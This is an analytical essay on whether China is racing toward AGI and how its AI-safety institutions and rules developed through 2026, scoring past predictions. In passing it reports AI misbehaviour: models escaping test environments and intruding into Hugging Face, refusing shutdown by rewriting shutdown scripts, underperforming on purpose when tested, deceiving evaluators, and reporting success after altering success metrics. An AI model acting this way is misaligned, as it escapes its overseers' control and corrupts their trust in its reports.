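The journalist Garrison Lovely looked for that evidence the same day. In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, he wrote that the commission's 793-page report mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always while recommending that the United States race to build it. He found mistakes that suggested the commission didn't know the field well, such as a description of OpenAI as "a closed model". The report's definition of AGI was also confused, because it described systems "as good as or better than" people and then required them to surpass the sharpest minds at every task.

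Lovely compared the claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet lead and the Soviet Union turned out to have four intercontinental missiles. The comparison is a fair warning about how such claims spread, but it isn't evidence about China. He wrote that he was "not asserting that China is definitively NOT rushing to build AGI."

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern made a less careful claim in a comment that Lovely added to the article: "There is no Chinese Manhattan Project. There is no race." Gwern argued that nobody in China would risk a billion dollars on training a single model without enthusiastic support from the top of the government. China would let the Americans go first, Gwern thought, then catch up a few years later and sell the results more cheaply.

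Gwern relied on Steve Hsu, a physicist and podcaster who had just met Chinese investors, officials and researchers. Gwern found Hsu's report of Chinese disinterest more credible because Hsu had long talked up Chinese technology. *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower* quotes Hsu describing "quiet confidence and a sense of inevitability", which Gwern interpreted as apathy. That changed the meaning of Hsu's report, because people who are sure they will catch up may be working very hard at it.

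The most detailed denial came earlier, in 2023, when a user called Eva_B posted *The AGI Race Between the US and China Doesn't Exist* on LessWrong, a forum where people have long debated AI risk. Eva_B argued that China had "neither the resources nor any interest" in competing with the United States by scaling up large language models.

The resources were the enormous clusters of chips needed to train a model like GPT-4. Since October 2022, American export controls had restricted sales to China of both advanced chips and the machines for making them. China had been trying to build an advanced chip industry since the 1990s without success. Eva_B expected the gap to widen, because an aging population and rising labor costs would leave the government less money to close it.

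The lack of interest was political, because nobody could guarantee that a powerful language model would never mention the Tiananmen Square massacre. Eva_B therefore expected either that Chinese models would stay weak, or that a company would release a strong one, cause a scandal, and the government would shut it down.

Eva_B weakened the first argument in a footnote to the post, conceding that the controls were "not having a very strong impact" on training yet because Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's H800. That chip exchanged data with other chips more slowly than Nvidia's best, and Eva_B thought this would put a hard limit on larger models. The argument therefore depended on Chinese engineers not finding a way around the slow connections.

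Some readers objected at once. One noted that China had built 162 of the world's 500 largest supercomputers and seemed willing to make up for lower quality with quantity. Another replied that most of these probably predated the controls. The first reader also doubted that people have much reason to fear a catastrophe if they expect officials to spot and block uncontrollable AI. This is a good objection, because a system that resists correction might give officials no clear warning, unlike a forbidden sentence, which a censor can recognize.

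Connor Leahy, a campaigner on AI risk, said in a podcast recorded around the same time that there was "no appreciable risk from non-Western countries".

### The post-mortem on LessWrong

In 2025, after DeepSeek had changed many people's view of Chinese AI, another LessWrong user collected these statements in *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*. The user listed Eva_B, Leahy, Lovely and several others under "bad predictions", and accused the community of having been "confidently wrong in a specific direction" without admitting it. The list is too selective to show how often people on the forum were wrong, but two of the people named in it replied.

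Leahy answered that American companies alone had been driving the race when he spoke, and that others had joined since. He compared his critic to someone who uses the 2008 recession to mock a person for saying in 2006 that there was no recession. The comparison doesn't quite work, because Leahy had used the word "risk", and saying there is no appreciable risk of a recession is a forecast rather than a description of the present. He did concede the main point, that by 2025 the race was no longer purely American, and said his more recent interviews reflected this.

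Lovely objected, correctly, that he had made no prediction. He had questioned Helberg's evidence and expressly left the larger question open. He agreed that Gwern's remark about a lack of interest and investment had held up less well. But he thought DeepSeek's V3 and R1 had made AI cheaper without advancing the best available capabilities, and he saw neither as evidence that "China" was racing to AGI. He wrote that by the same standard the United States wasn't racing either, though some American companies were.

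The author then asked what would change Lovely's mind. Lovely suggested a dramatic step, such as moving large amounts of computing power into projects that the government owned or contracted. The author rejected that test because China had "obviously caught up" whether or not it had a centralized strategy.

Another reader had asked for evidence that Chinese laboratories or the Party were trying to build AGI, rather than useful products that kept pace with the West. The author pointed to the quality of Chinese models. As the reader pointed out, this doesn't answer the question, because a company can build an excellent language model without believing in AGI. In much of the thread, both sides accepted that China had good models and no visible Manhattan Project, but disagreed about whether to call that a race.

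### What counts as racing?

People in these arguments used the word in three ways:

- **Catching up:** Chinese developers try to match the best American models, whatever they think about AGI.
- **Seeking AGI:** Chinese developers or officials set out to build AI that is as capable as people across the board.
- **A crash program:** the state concentrates chips, money and researchers on getting to AGI first.

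China has clearly been catching up. It has also been seeking AGI, in the sense that, according to Transformer, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build it. The Party's aims are much harder to establish.

The Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research group, warned against assuming that the Party is indifferent to AGI. Local governments had run AGI pilot projects since 2020, Shanghai had classified AGI's subfields, and in April 2025 Xi urged the Politburo to "win the advantage" in AI. On this reading, spreading AI through the economy and advancing its frontier are parts of a single strategy. That is plausible, but Xi was talking about AI in general, and a local pilot project costs little compared with training a frontier model.

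National plans suggest less urgency. The State Council's AI Plus opinions don't mention AGI, and the five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for it. The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, also translates as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so an official who uses it may mean a tool with many applications rather than a machine that outthinks people.

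Foreigners can easily overlook some Chinese work on AGI because it doesn't depend on ever larger language models. According to CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development*, researchers in Wuhan are testing an "embodied" approach, in which AI agents learn by interacting with a real environment, and there are plans to extend it nationwide. The partners include Huawei and an institute of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. This work is reasonable evidence that parts of the state want AGI, though not that they are in a hurry.

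There is no comparable evidence of a crash program. Transformer reported in 2026 that the government had made no concerted move to centralize computing power, which a state effort to reach AGI by scaling would need.

The verdicts depend heavily on which meaning the reader chooses:

| Judgment | Catching up | Seeking AGI | Crash program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt, 2023: a pause would simply benefit China | Too vague | Too vague | Too vague |
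| Eva_B, 2023: China has neither the resources nor the interest | Failed | Mixed | Held |
| Leahy, 2023: no appreciable risk from non-Western countries | Failed | Failed | Held |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024: China can compete once the Party wakes up | Held | Still open | Still open |
| Helberg, 2024: China is racing towards AGI | Held | Mixed | Failed |
| Lovely, 2024: the commission's report has no evidence for Helberg's claim | Mixed | Held | Held |
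| Gwern, 2024: there is no race | Mixed | Mixed | Held |

Helberg's claim that China was racing holds up best if "racing" means catching up. But he said "towards AGI", on a day when his commission was asking for an American Manhattan Project, and many listeners would have thought he meant that China already had a similar project. As far as anyone can tell from public evidence, it did not. The verdict on his claim that China was seeking AGI is mixed, because it fits several Chinese companies much better than it fits the central government.

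Eva_B was partly right about chips, which are still scarce in China, but wrong to conclude that Chinese models would therefore stay weak. The political forecast also failed, because the government let Chinese companies release strong models that avoid most taboo subjects. The post was mainly meant to persuade American companies that they had no direct competitors in China, so its wrong forecast about China catching up matters more than its correct one about a crash program.

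The verdict on Gwern's claim about catching up is mixed but more favorable. Gwern was right that China could do world-class work once others had shown the way. But Chinese companies followed sooner than "a few years later" suggests, and with more money than Gwern expected. Lovely's claim was about a report, so what China did later can't affect it. It is mixed under the first meaning only because the report did record the Party's wish to lead the world in AI, as Lovely himself noted.

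Aschenbrenner was right that China could still compete, although its companies became competitive before the Party had clearly "woken up". A two-year scorecard on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *Situational Awareness* (2026), graded eight of his major predictions. It found three on track, four open or too early to grade, and one clearly wrong, which was that open-source models would fade. That error affects his argument about China because he had treated secrecy as essential to keeping a lead, and Chinese companies have become competitive while giving away some of their best models.

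None of these verdicts establishes whether Chinese developers disregard safety, because a company can test its models carefully or not at all, whether it is chasing the frontier or falling behind.

### Did China nationalize AI research?

*AI 2027* contains the most specific forecast of a Chinese crash program. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario in April 2025. In it, China's leaders start taking AGI seriously by mid-2026 and nationalize AI research. A fictional company called DeepCent leads a collective that controls almost half of the country's AI computing power. Over 80 percent of new Chinese chips (all of them, in the group's summary) go to a Centralized Development Zone beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. The zone holds millions of chips and accounts for about 10 percent of the world's AI computing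 power.

None of this had visibly happened by early December 2026. Chinese technology companies were still competing for chips. In June, large firms were increasingly buying Nvidia's export-controlled B300 chips directly rather than through intermediaries, according to press reports summarized in ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026). DeepSeek raised 50 billion yuan (about 7 billion dollars) from investors including the Chinese government, but its founder, Liang Wenfeng, kept full voting control, which would be unusual in a nationalized industry.

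A secret program is possible, but a data center with millions of chips and its own nuclear plant would be hard to hide, and companies would probably have noticed if most of the country's new chips had stopped reaching them. The forecast that China would nationalize AI research by mid-2026 has therefore failed. The forecast of a development zone during 2026 has a few weeks left and is very unlikely to come true.

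In February 2026, Eli Lifland and Kokotajlo graded only their own scenario's predictions for 2025, so they did not assess nationalization. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, they found that progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace they had depicted. For example, the scenario had a model scoring 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, by mid-2025, but actual progress on the test was slower than they expected.

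The same 65 percent ratio describes the pace of AI progress, which a decision by the Party leadership needn't follow. If the ratio were applied to the China forecast anyway, the forecast could look late instead of wrong. Mid-2026 was about 15 months after publication, so at 65 percent of the pace, the same point would arrive after 15 / 0.65, or about 23 months, in early 2027. But extending the deadline would break the rule that a missed date counts as a failure.

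*AI 2027* deserves credit for making a forecast that could fail. It described its scenario as a best guess and highly uncertain, so one wrong detail isn't a surprise. Traders on a small play-money market were more skeptical of this detail, at one point giving a 9 percent chance that the Party would nationalize AI research, according to Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*. If the Party hasn't done so by the end of the year, the traders' 9 percent forecast will earn a Brier score of 0.09², or about 0.01.

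Chinese coverage of the AI 2027 scenario gives another small clue. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* describes a mainstream Chinese outlet that reported on the scenario but left out the race between the US and China for superintelligence. Officials may have wanted the subject kept quiet, or a cautious writer may have dropped it unprompted, and one article isn't enough to tell which.

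### Where do Chinese laboratories stand in late 2026?

Chinese laboratories are close behind the American leaders. In June 2026 Jie Tang, a cofounder of Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), predicted that China would have a model on par with Anthropic's Claude Mythos before the end of the year. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* treated this as roughly plausible, and took the release of Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, as a sign that Chinese developers were getting close. Tang's forecast is still open. Anthropic had already built Mythos by June, so a Chinese company that matched it in December would be at least six months behind on that measure.

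A gap of that size doesn't matter for many purposes. When two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face used a Chinese model to work out what had happened. Sebastian Mallaby tells the story in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models, It's About Compute*. This is only one case, but a company investigating a serious break-in had good reason to choose a capable tool.

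Computing power is a greater weakness. Graylin and colleagues describe a shortage of leading chips that Chinese companies have learned to manage but haven't overcome. Huawei compensates for weaker chips by linking many of them together, as many as 8,192 in its Atlas 950 SuperPoD. This is largely what Eva_B's critic expected in 2023. Continuing demand for Nvidia's B300 suggests that Huawei's clusters aren't yet a full substitute. Safety evaluations also have to compete for these scarce chips with training and serving customers.

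Aschenbrenner's forecast that China could outbuild the United States has not come true so far, though he expected it to take a few years. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Transformer that American companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centers. He sees Chinese developers racing in other ways, by making AI more efficient, getting more people to use it and building it into machines. Chinese developers also have smaller budgets. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. DeepSeek's new funding narrows the gap, but a large one remains.

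Companies and the state still describe different aims. Several founders say they want AGI, while people close to the government more often talk about spreading AI widely. On the eve of the Shanghai conference in July 2026, Yuyuan Tantian (2026), the account linked to the state broadcaster, summed up its conversations with people in ministries, research institutes and internet companies in the phrase "benefit others in order to strengthen yourself." That aim is competitive, but it doesn't require reaching AGI first. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin also accepts that the competition is real, but doubts that it has a single finish line that gives the winner a permanent advantage.

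How Beijing handled a Chinese model as capable as Mythos would be better evidence of the Party's priorities than any of these statements. According to ChinaTalk, Mythos's potential for cyberattacks so alarmed the White House that it now in effect approves frontier models before release. Beijing would have to decide whether to license such a model, restrict access to it or let the company publish it. If it restricted access, Eva_B's forecast that the Party would not tolerate powerful AI would look more accurate than it does now.

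## Did professed concern turn into institutions and rules?

If a Chinese company built a model that officials considered dangerous, the government's response would depend partly on what testing bodies and rules were already in place. In 2023 and 2024, Western analysts reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether China was taking such dangers seriously.

Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley of CNAS thought that professed concern in China was not turning into institutions and rules. In *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2023), they argued that AI accidents were a graver danger in China than anywhere else. Fifteen months later, Sheehan wrote that Chinese concern about extreme risks was growing quickly, and he named the evidence that would show how far that concern went. China has since created an institution and issued a good deal of guidance on loss of control, but its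 binding rules for AI companies are still mostly about content.

### Why expect a catastrophe?

Drexel and Kelley began with polling in which nearly four in five Chinese people thought the benefits of AI outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans. They attributed this optimism to "disaster amnesia". After an American industrial accident, journalists and legislators usually push for new safety rules. Chinese officials suppress news of accidents in their own country, so the public can't demand reform and the government has less reason to learn from them. When two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou in 2011, officials promised improvements and buried the wreckage.

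They thought ambition would make this worse, because a country trying to overtake a leader often accepts risks that the leader avoids. They also expected Beijing to handle an AI emergency badly. Local officials who report bad news may damage their careers, so they hide it while the problem grows. The government concealed the SARS outbreak of 2002 for about four months. In the winter of 2019 to 2020, it took weeks to acknowledge that COVID spread between people.

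The argument is strongest on crisis management, where Drexel and Kelley had several similar cases spread over decades. It is weaker on AI because they listed only failures, which doesn't show how often Chinese officials manage a dangerous technology well. Their example of He Jiankui, the scientist who produced the first gene-edited babies, is also evidence both for and against their argument, because he received praise in China at first but went to prison after an international outcry.

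They conceded that China's AI drive had not yet caused a crisis. But a lack of reported accidents does little to refute them, because if officials hide accidents, few would be reported even if many occurred.

Drexel and Kelley anticipated the objection that Beijing had been quicker than Washington to regulate AI. They answered that much of this legislation was meant only to keep companies obedient to the government and competitive with Western ones. This claim is fairly easy to check, unlike the comparison of dangers.

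### What did Sheehan say to watch?

Sheehan's newest evidence was the decision from the Communist Party's Third Plenum in July 2024, a meeting where Party leaders set economic and social policy for about five years. The Party's English version calls for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan's more literal translation, an AI safety "supervision and regulation system", sounds more like rules that companies would have to follow.

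Official commentary left unclear what the leaders had in mind. The explainer that accompanied the decision mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, but not the extreme risks that worry Western researchers. A later op-ed in the Party's newspaper, the People's Daily, did call for research into "frontier safety technology" and into keeping large general-purpose models controllable. A senior official in Jiangsu Province wrote it, so it is weaker evidence of what the leadership meant than the explainer is.

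Sheehan therefore looked ahead to what the government would do:

- It might create or strengthen institutions that work on the safety of the most advanced AI. A body like the American and British AI safety institutes, whose core work is testing models, would be an even stronger signal.
- Regulators might adopt the tests that Chinese laboratories were developing, and require companies to run them.
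- The government might act in other ways on the July 2024 call for oversight.

These are indicators rather than forecasts, so whether they appear doesn't count for or against Sheehan's accuracy. His one forecast about institutions was that China was unlikely to simply copy the American and British model.

### What is CnAISDA?

China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025, less than six months after Sheehan's article. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reconstructs the association's origins from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents.

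They found that the initiative came mainly from a small group of scholars with good connections in government and abroad. The group included Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, the former diplomat Fu Ying and Zeng Yi, a scientist who had warned the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. After Britain and the United States announced their safety institutes at Bletchley, these scholars wanted a Chinese counterpart. Others wanted to run it, and during 2024 several groups appeared to be bidding for the role. Websites were also set up that purported to represent a Chinese safety institute.

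The government backed a network of existing organizations instead of choosing one of them. Its members include Tsinghua University, CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The oddest member is the China Center for Information Industry Development, an industry ministry body with little background in AI. Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to provide administrative support, or to represent economic development in a group full of people worried about safety.

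CnAISDA mainly represents China in conversations with foreign governments and institutes. Some of its members test models, but the association itself does not, and it has no known authority over developers. In June 2025 it appeared to have no staff, research team or budget of its own, whereas the British institute had more than 100 employees and about £50 million a year. Its website was only in English, and it shared an address with Tsinghua. Its Chinese name puts development before safety, the reverse of the English order.

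CnAISDA is weak evidence of official concern by the standard of costly signals, since an association without a budget costs the state very little. Singer and colleagues thought that its founders were sincerely worried, but that the government supported them mostly because it wanted a seat at international meetings.

The text that the association circulated at its launch counts in its favor, because it called for early-warning thresholds for AI that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". France and India had announced their own counterparts the previous month without discussing whether advanced AI might be hard to control. If the founders had only wanted an invitation, they could have chosen a less alarming subject.

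### How did loss of control move through the Framework?

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the best record of how official thinking changed, because Technical Committee 260 (TC260) has published three versions of it, each a year apart. TC260 writes many of China's AI standards under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) puts loss of control last in a long list of risks, under the heading of ethics. One sentence covers the possibility that AI might acquire resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and try to take control from people. The framework devotes more words to the danger that foreign governments would cut off China's supply of chips and software. Still, its sentence on loss of control is far more explicit than the "robot alienation" of 2017 or the line about human control in the science ministry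 committee's 2021 norms.

The second version of TC260's framework, issued in September 2025, adds that AI might make a sudden and unexpected "leap" in intelligence before seeking power, according to the China Daily article *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025). Regulators who expect such a leap cannot wait for warning signs, as they could if they expected gradual progress.

The committee also added a governing principle, "trustworthy application and preventing loss of control", and a list of rules for trustworthy AI. The first rule is that people should keep the final decision at critical stages. Sheehan and Singer noted that the law professor Hong Yanqing considered the treatment of extreme risks among the most important updates. Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Lab called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap", though in a commentary on the regulator's own website, where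 criticism would have been surprising.

TC260 released the third version on September 14, 2026, at the opening of the annual Cybersecurity Week, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). It again listed escape from human control among AI's possible effects on society, but it now also described misbehavior that models had already shown. In a section on flaws in the models themselves, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists taking permissions without authorization, refusing users' instructions, hiding abilities and deceiving evaluators. A text box, which cites industry reports, gives examples:

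- Some models refused to shut down when users told them to, and rewrote or disabled the shutdown script.
- Some noticed that they were being tested, then deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done.
- Some broke out of isolated test environments to improve their scores and intruded into real systems outside.

TC260 did not name the models, but the last example closely resembles the OpenAI models' intrusion into Hugging Face two months earlier.

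In the preface, TC260 went further and wrote that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own improvement. It called for attention and vigilance over whether AI's pace and direction will exceed what people can foresee and control. Two years earlier, the committee had treated this risk as hypothetical and put it at the end of its list. Now it cited reported incidents and raised the risk on the first page. But in the same document it called innovation the "first priority" and promised regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try new products with some tolerance for mistakes.

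In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke inferred from the English edition that TC260 was clearly aiming at Western readers. This is weak evidence, because the first two versions also came out in English. The release came less than two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, but the timing is weak evidence too, because TC260 had also published the previous versions in September.

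None of the three versions is binding. Wen Yuheng, a scholar of AI law in Beijing, told the state broadcaster in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that the third version is guidance, but that regulators can judge companies against it. A company that ignores it therefore takes some risk, especially since Chinese regulators have wide discretion.

Sheehan and Singer expected China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. TC260 published a draft plan for standards four months after the first version of the guidance. The clearest move from guidance to binding standards so far is in the labeling of AI-generated content, where some standards took effect in 2025.

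### What about agents, and the planned AI law?

In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. Under the guidelines, developers should get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior by agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

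The guidelines also name "operational loss of control" as a risk, next to data poisoning and software vulnerabilities. In that context, the phrase is less dramatic than it sounds in English. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of loss of control in Chinese writing on AI. The general term, *shikong*, can mean that people can no longer manage a machine, or just that the machine isn't working properly. The 2024 Framework used it in the second sense too, for failures in systems such as self-driving cars. Even if the phrase covers only malfunctions, the guidelines call for something useful, because a company that can interrupt a faulty agent is better prepared for one that resists.

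The guidelines are best described as official guidance that agencies expect companies to follow, and are therefore weaker than the regulations on algorithms and deepfakes, although Reuters wrote that they "require" these abilities.

China still has no general law on AI. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into one. Research is an early stage of lawmaking, and it is unknown whether such a law would cover loss of control.

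Progress on the wider system has also been slow. In April 2025 the Politburo called for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response at a study session on AI. Xi asked for almost the same list at the Shanghai conference in July 2026, adding laws and regulations, and TC260 repeated it that September. The systems were probably still unfinished in July 2026, since leaders were still asking for them fifteen months after the study session.

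| Measure | What it does about loss of control | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Party decision, July 2024 | Calls for AI safety oversight without naming the risk | Instruction to officials; no duties for companies |
| Framework 1.0, September 2024 | Describes a future scenario | Voluntary |
| CnAISDA, February 2025 | Discusses catastrophic risks with foreigners | No known regulatory power |
| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Adds a principle and a sharper scenario | Voluntary |
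| Content safety standards, in force November 2025 | Almost nothing | Binding in practice for public chatbots |
| Guidelines on agents, May 2026 | Ask developers to be able to interrupt agents | Official guidance |
| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Describes reported misbehavior and self-improvement | Voluntary |
| General AI law | Unknown | Not yet in existence |

### Is "safety" mostly censorship?

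Alex Colville's skepticism rests on the fifth row of that table. Before a company can legally launch a model to the Chinese public, it must file the model with the Cyberspace Administration and meet the agency's standards. The Chinese state could use this checkpoint to stop an uncontrollable model. But China Media Project showed that the standards put political security first.

A set of sample questions, partly written by an organization central to drafting the standards, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and some academic research or public art as a possible form of terrorism and extremism. Colville also asked three approved Chinese models to recommend exchange programs for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek praised the government's efforts and recommended no programs. Alibaba's model suggested some but added similar praise.

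In December 2024, seventeen of the same companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance that the industry ministry guides. Scott Singer saw strong similarities to the commitments Western developers had made in Seoul. Colville replied that ten of the seventeen had contributed to the content standards, which were already in preparation when they signed. He concluded that the companies probably understood "AI safety and security" in the Party's sense.

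That conclusion only partly follows. Taking part in the standards shows that the companies knew the official meaning of safety and worked with it, as any company that wants to operate in China must, but they may also have had another meaning in mind. Colville's evidence is much stronger on the state's priorities than on the companies' beliefs.

Other official statements support his view on priorities. The day before the third Framework appeared, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that advanced American models such as Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. A government can fear AI in an adversary's hands, as this warning does, without worrying that its own systems will escape. Thorbecke reports that Beijing has also dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" meant to hold China back.

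### What do Chinese developers test and publish?

In 2024 Sheehan observed that most Chinese research on the safety of advanced AI came from universities, and that the leading companies published little compared with their American counterparts. Later evidence suggests modest improvement, although few of the developers in Concordia AI's survey had published results of risk evaluations. Three Chinese companies had signed the Seoul commitments by early 2025, Zhipu at the Seoul summit and MiniMax and 01.AI in Paris.

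Chinese institutions have been frank about gaps in testing. In January 2026, CAICT, a member of CnAISDA, wrote that defenses for AI safety were still exploratory and that testing was becoming harder. In September, Wang Zhiwei, a division head at a technical center of the Cyberspace Administration, said that China urgently needed regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' guardrails. 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reported the remark in its coverage of the new Framework. An official has little reason to exaggerate such a gap on state media, so his remark is good evidence that the gap existed.

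In June 2026, a researcher at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations wrote in the Chinese edition of the Global Times, 环球时报 (2026), that developers of powerful models should publish standardized safety reports, that outside evaluators should check companies' own tests, and that regulation should shift its focus from reviewing content to authorizing capabilities. These proposals suggest that such reports and checks were not yet standard. The researcher saw misuse as the more urgent danger and thought debate about whether AI had a will of its own distracted from it, so the proposals were not mainly about loss of control.

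By then, the companies had their own reasons to pay attention. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. Reuters describes the environment as belonging to Britain's AI Security Institute, while Thorbecke attributes the finding to Frontier Security, an American company. Both accounts could be correct if Frontier Security used an environment that the institute had built. Neither Reuters nor Thorbecke credits Moonshot with discovering the problem.

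The evidence on DeepSeek is slightly better. Thorbecke reports that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, co-wrote a recent paper warning that agents' behavior can be "untrustworthy". The warning is some evidence that the company's leadership takes the problem seriously, but it doesn't show how the company tests its models before release.

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, gave a different explanation for the muted concern. He wondered whether Chinese models were advanced enough to encounter the risks Americans were debating, and said developers might need to speed up to "also feel the risks", though he acknowledged the need for balance. Having less advanced models is a poor reason to delay work on control, because a company that starts only after its models become dangerous may have too little time. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab also doubts the premise, arguing that many Westerners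 underestimate how far along China is in building AI that improves itself, partly because Chinese researchers describe the work in different terms.

### What can be said against the skeptics?

A desire for political control can lead to concern about runaway AI, though Colville presents the two as rival meanings of safety. Sheehan and Singer pointed out that an AI system beyond human control would also be beyond the Party's control. A government that won't tolerate an unapproved answer about Taiwan has an obvious reason to fear a system that ignores its instructions altogether. Xi's recent remarks suggest that he has made this connection, though the argument alone doesn't prove that Chinese leaders have.

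Xi told the Shanghai conference in July 2026 that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The quotation appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements compiled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that considers advanced AI extremely dangerous. MIRI wants the United States and China to coordinate, and its memo includes no contrary evidence, so the length of the list shows little about how typical these statements are. But Xi's sentence is public and clear, and officials throughout the Chinese system study his speeches for guidance.

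The content rules have also given regulators tools they could use for other purposes. The filing system already requires companies to undergo tests before a public launch, and the Cyberspace Administration could add tests for deception or resistance to shutdown without creating a new procedure. The tests themselves would need more work. Ma Xingjun, a researcher at Fudan University, says that methods developed to keep models' content acceptable don't work well on agents (Zhang Jing, 2026, *当AI开始自己升级自己，人类如何握住方向盘？*).

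Ma's work suggests that company publications understate Chinese research on AI safety. His team studies how to make self-improving AI safe, and he has seen systems report success after quietly changing how success was measured. He thinks talk of an AI apocalypse is exaggerated but wants safety to keep pace with capability. Universities and state-backed laboratories do much of China's safety research, which a count of company publications would miss. The safety of a particular model, though, still depends mostly on its developer's precautions.

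### How do the two judgments score?

| Judgment or indicator | What happened by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Drexel and Kelley: AI accidents are a graver danger in China | The best-known escapes involved American models | Too vague to score |
| Drexel and Kelley: much AI legislation serves obedience and competitiveness | Content control still drives the binding rules | Held |
| Drexel and Kelley: Beijing has a "blithe attitude" to technological risk | Repeated official warnings, few duties for companies | Mixed |
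| Drexel and Kelley: Beijing would mishandle an AI crisis | No known crisis in China | Still open |
| Sheehan: concern is growing quickly | Loss of control moved into the Framework's principles and Xi's speeches | Held |
| Sheehan: China is unlikely to copy foreign institutes | It created a network without its own testing program | Held |
| Sheehan's indicator: a frontier safety institution | CnAISDA exists but does not test models | Partly met |
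| Sheehan's indicator: mandatory tests for extreme risks | None announced | Not met so far |
| Sheehan's indicator: action on the July 2024 call | New guidance but no general law | Partly met |

Drexel and Kelley's comparison of dangers is too vague to judge because they did not say how to measure it. The OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face is slight evidence against it, but American companies also had the most capable models and disclosed more of their failures. "Blithe" defensibly described much official behavior in May 2023. It no longer fits the regulator's documents or Xi's speeches, though it still fits the lack of required testing.

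Sheehan's judgment about attitudes has held up better than Drexel and Kelley's, but they were largely right about the purpose of the binding rules. Both can be true because Sheehan never claimed that concern had already changed those rules. He wrote that catching up with the United States remained a top priority, and that it was unclear exactly which risks the Party had in mind.

### Has any of this slowed anyone down?

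The content rules require companies to filter training data, maintain banks of test questions and wait for approval before a public launch. These requirements are a real burden, but they serve to control what models say, and they have not stopped Chinese companies from coming close to the leading American ones.

Judging by public evidence, the measures on loss of control have placed little burden on frontier developers. The Framework is voluntary, and CnAISDA has no known power over companies. Following the guidelines on agents will take some engineering work, but companies would want to do much of it anyway, since customers also want to be able to stop an agent that misbehaves. No Chinese regulator is publicly known to have blocked a model, and no Chinese company to have delayed one, for fear of losing control of it. When officials restricted OpenClaw, they cited data security.

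Supporters of the Framework present it as having little effect on innovation. In a part of his interview that the Chinese-language site 华侨网 (2026) reposted, Wen Yuheng said that it would not hold back innovation, because precautions would be only as strict as the risk required. That principle is sensible for most products, but for frontier models it leaves open what officials would do if the risk were high and the necessary precaution was to stop training.

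## How quickly has the perceived gap reversed?

Since 2023, opinion about whether China or the United States worries more about AI risk has reversed roughly once a year. In August 2025 Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, argued in TIME magazine that China was taking AI safety seriously and that the United States should do the same. In September 2026 the heads of three American AI companies backed a slowdown to give safety work time to catch up. Changes in the United States explain more of the reversals than changes in China do. Some of the apparent reversal also comes from observers comparing governments at one time and companies at another.

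### From Western alarm to Chinese concern

In 2023 the alarm seemed to be mostly Western. By that September, talk of "superintelligence", AI that would surpass people at virtually everything, had spread from corners of Silicon Valley to heads of government, according to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2023). Sunak had referred to the threat after meeting AI executives, and Biden had described an Oval Office discussion of whether AI could "overtake human thinking and planning". Drexel and Kelley had drawn a contrast with China in May, calling Beijing's attitude to technological risk "blithe", and Truss drew a similar contrast in October.

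This picture left out Chinese scientists such as Zeng Yi, who had given the UN Security Council his warning about extinction.

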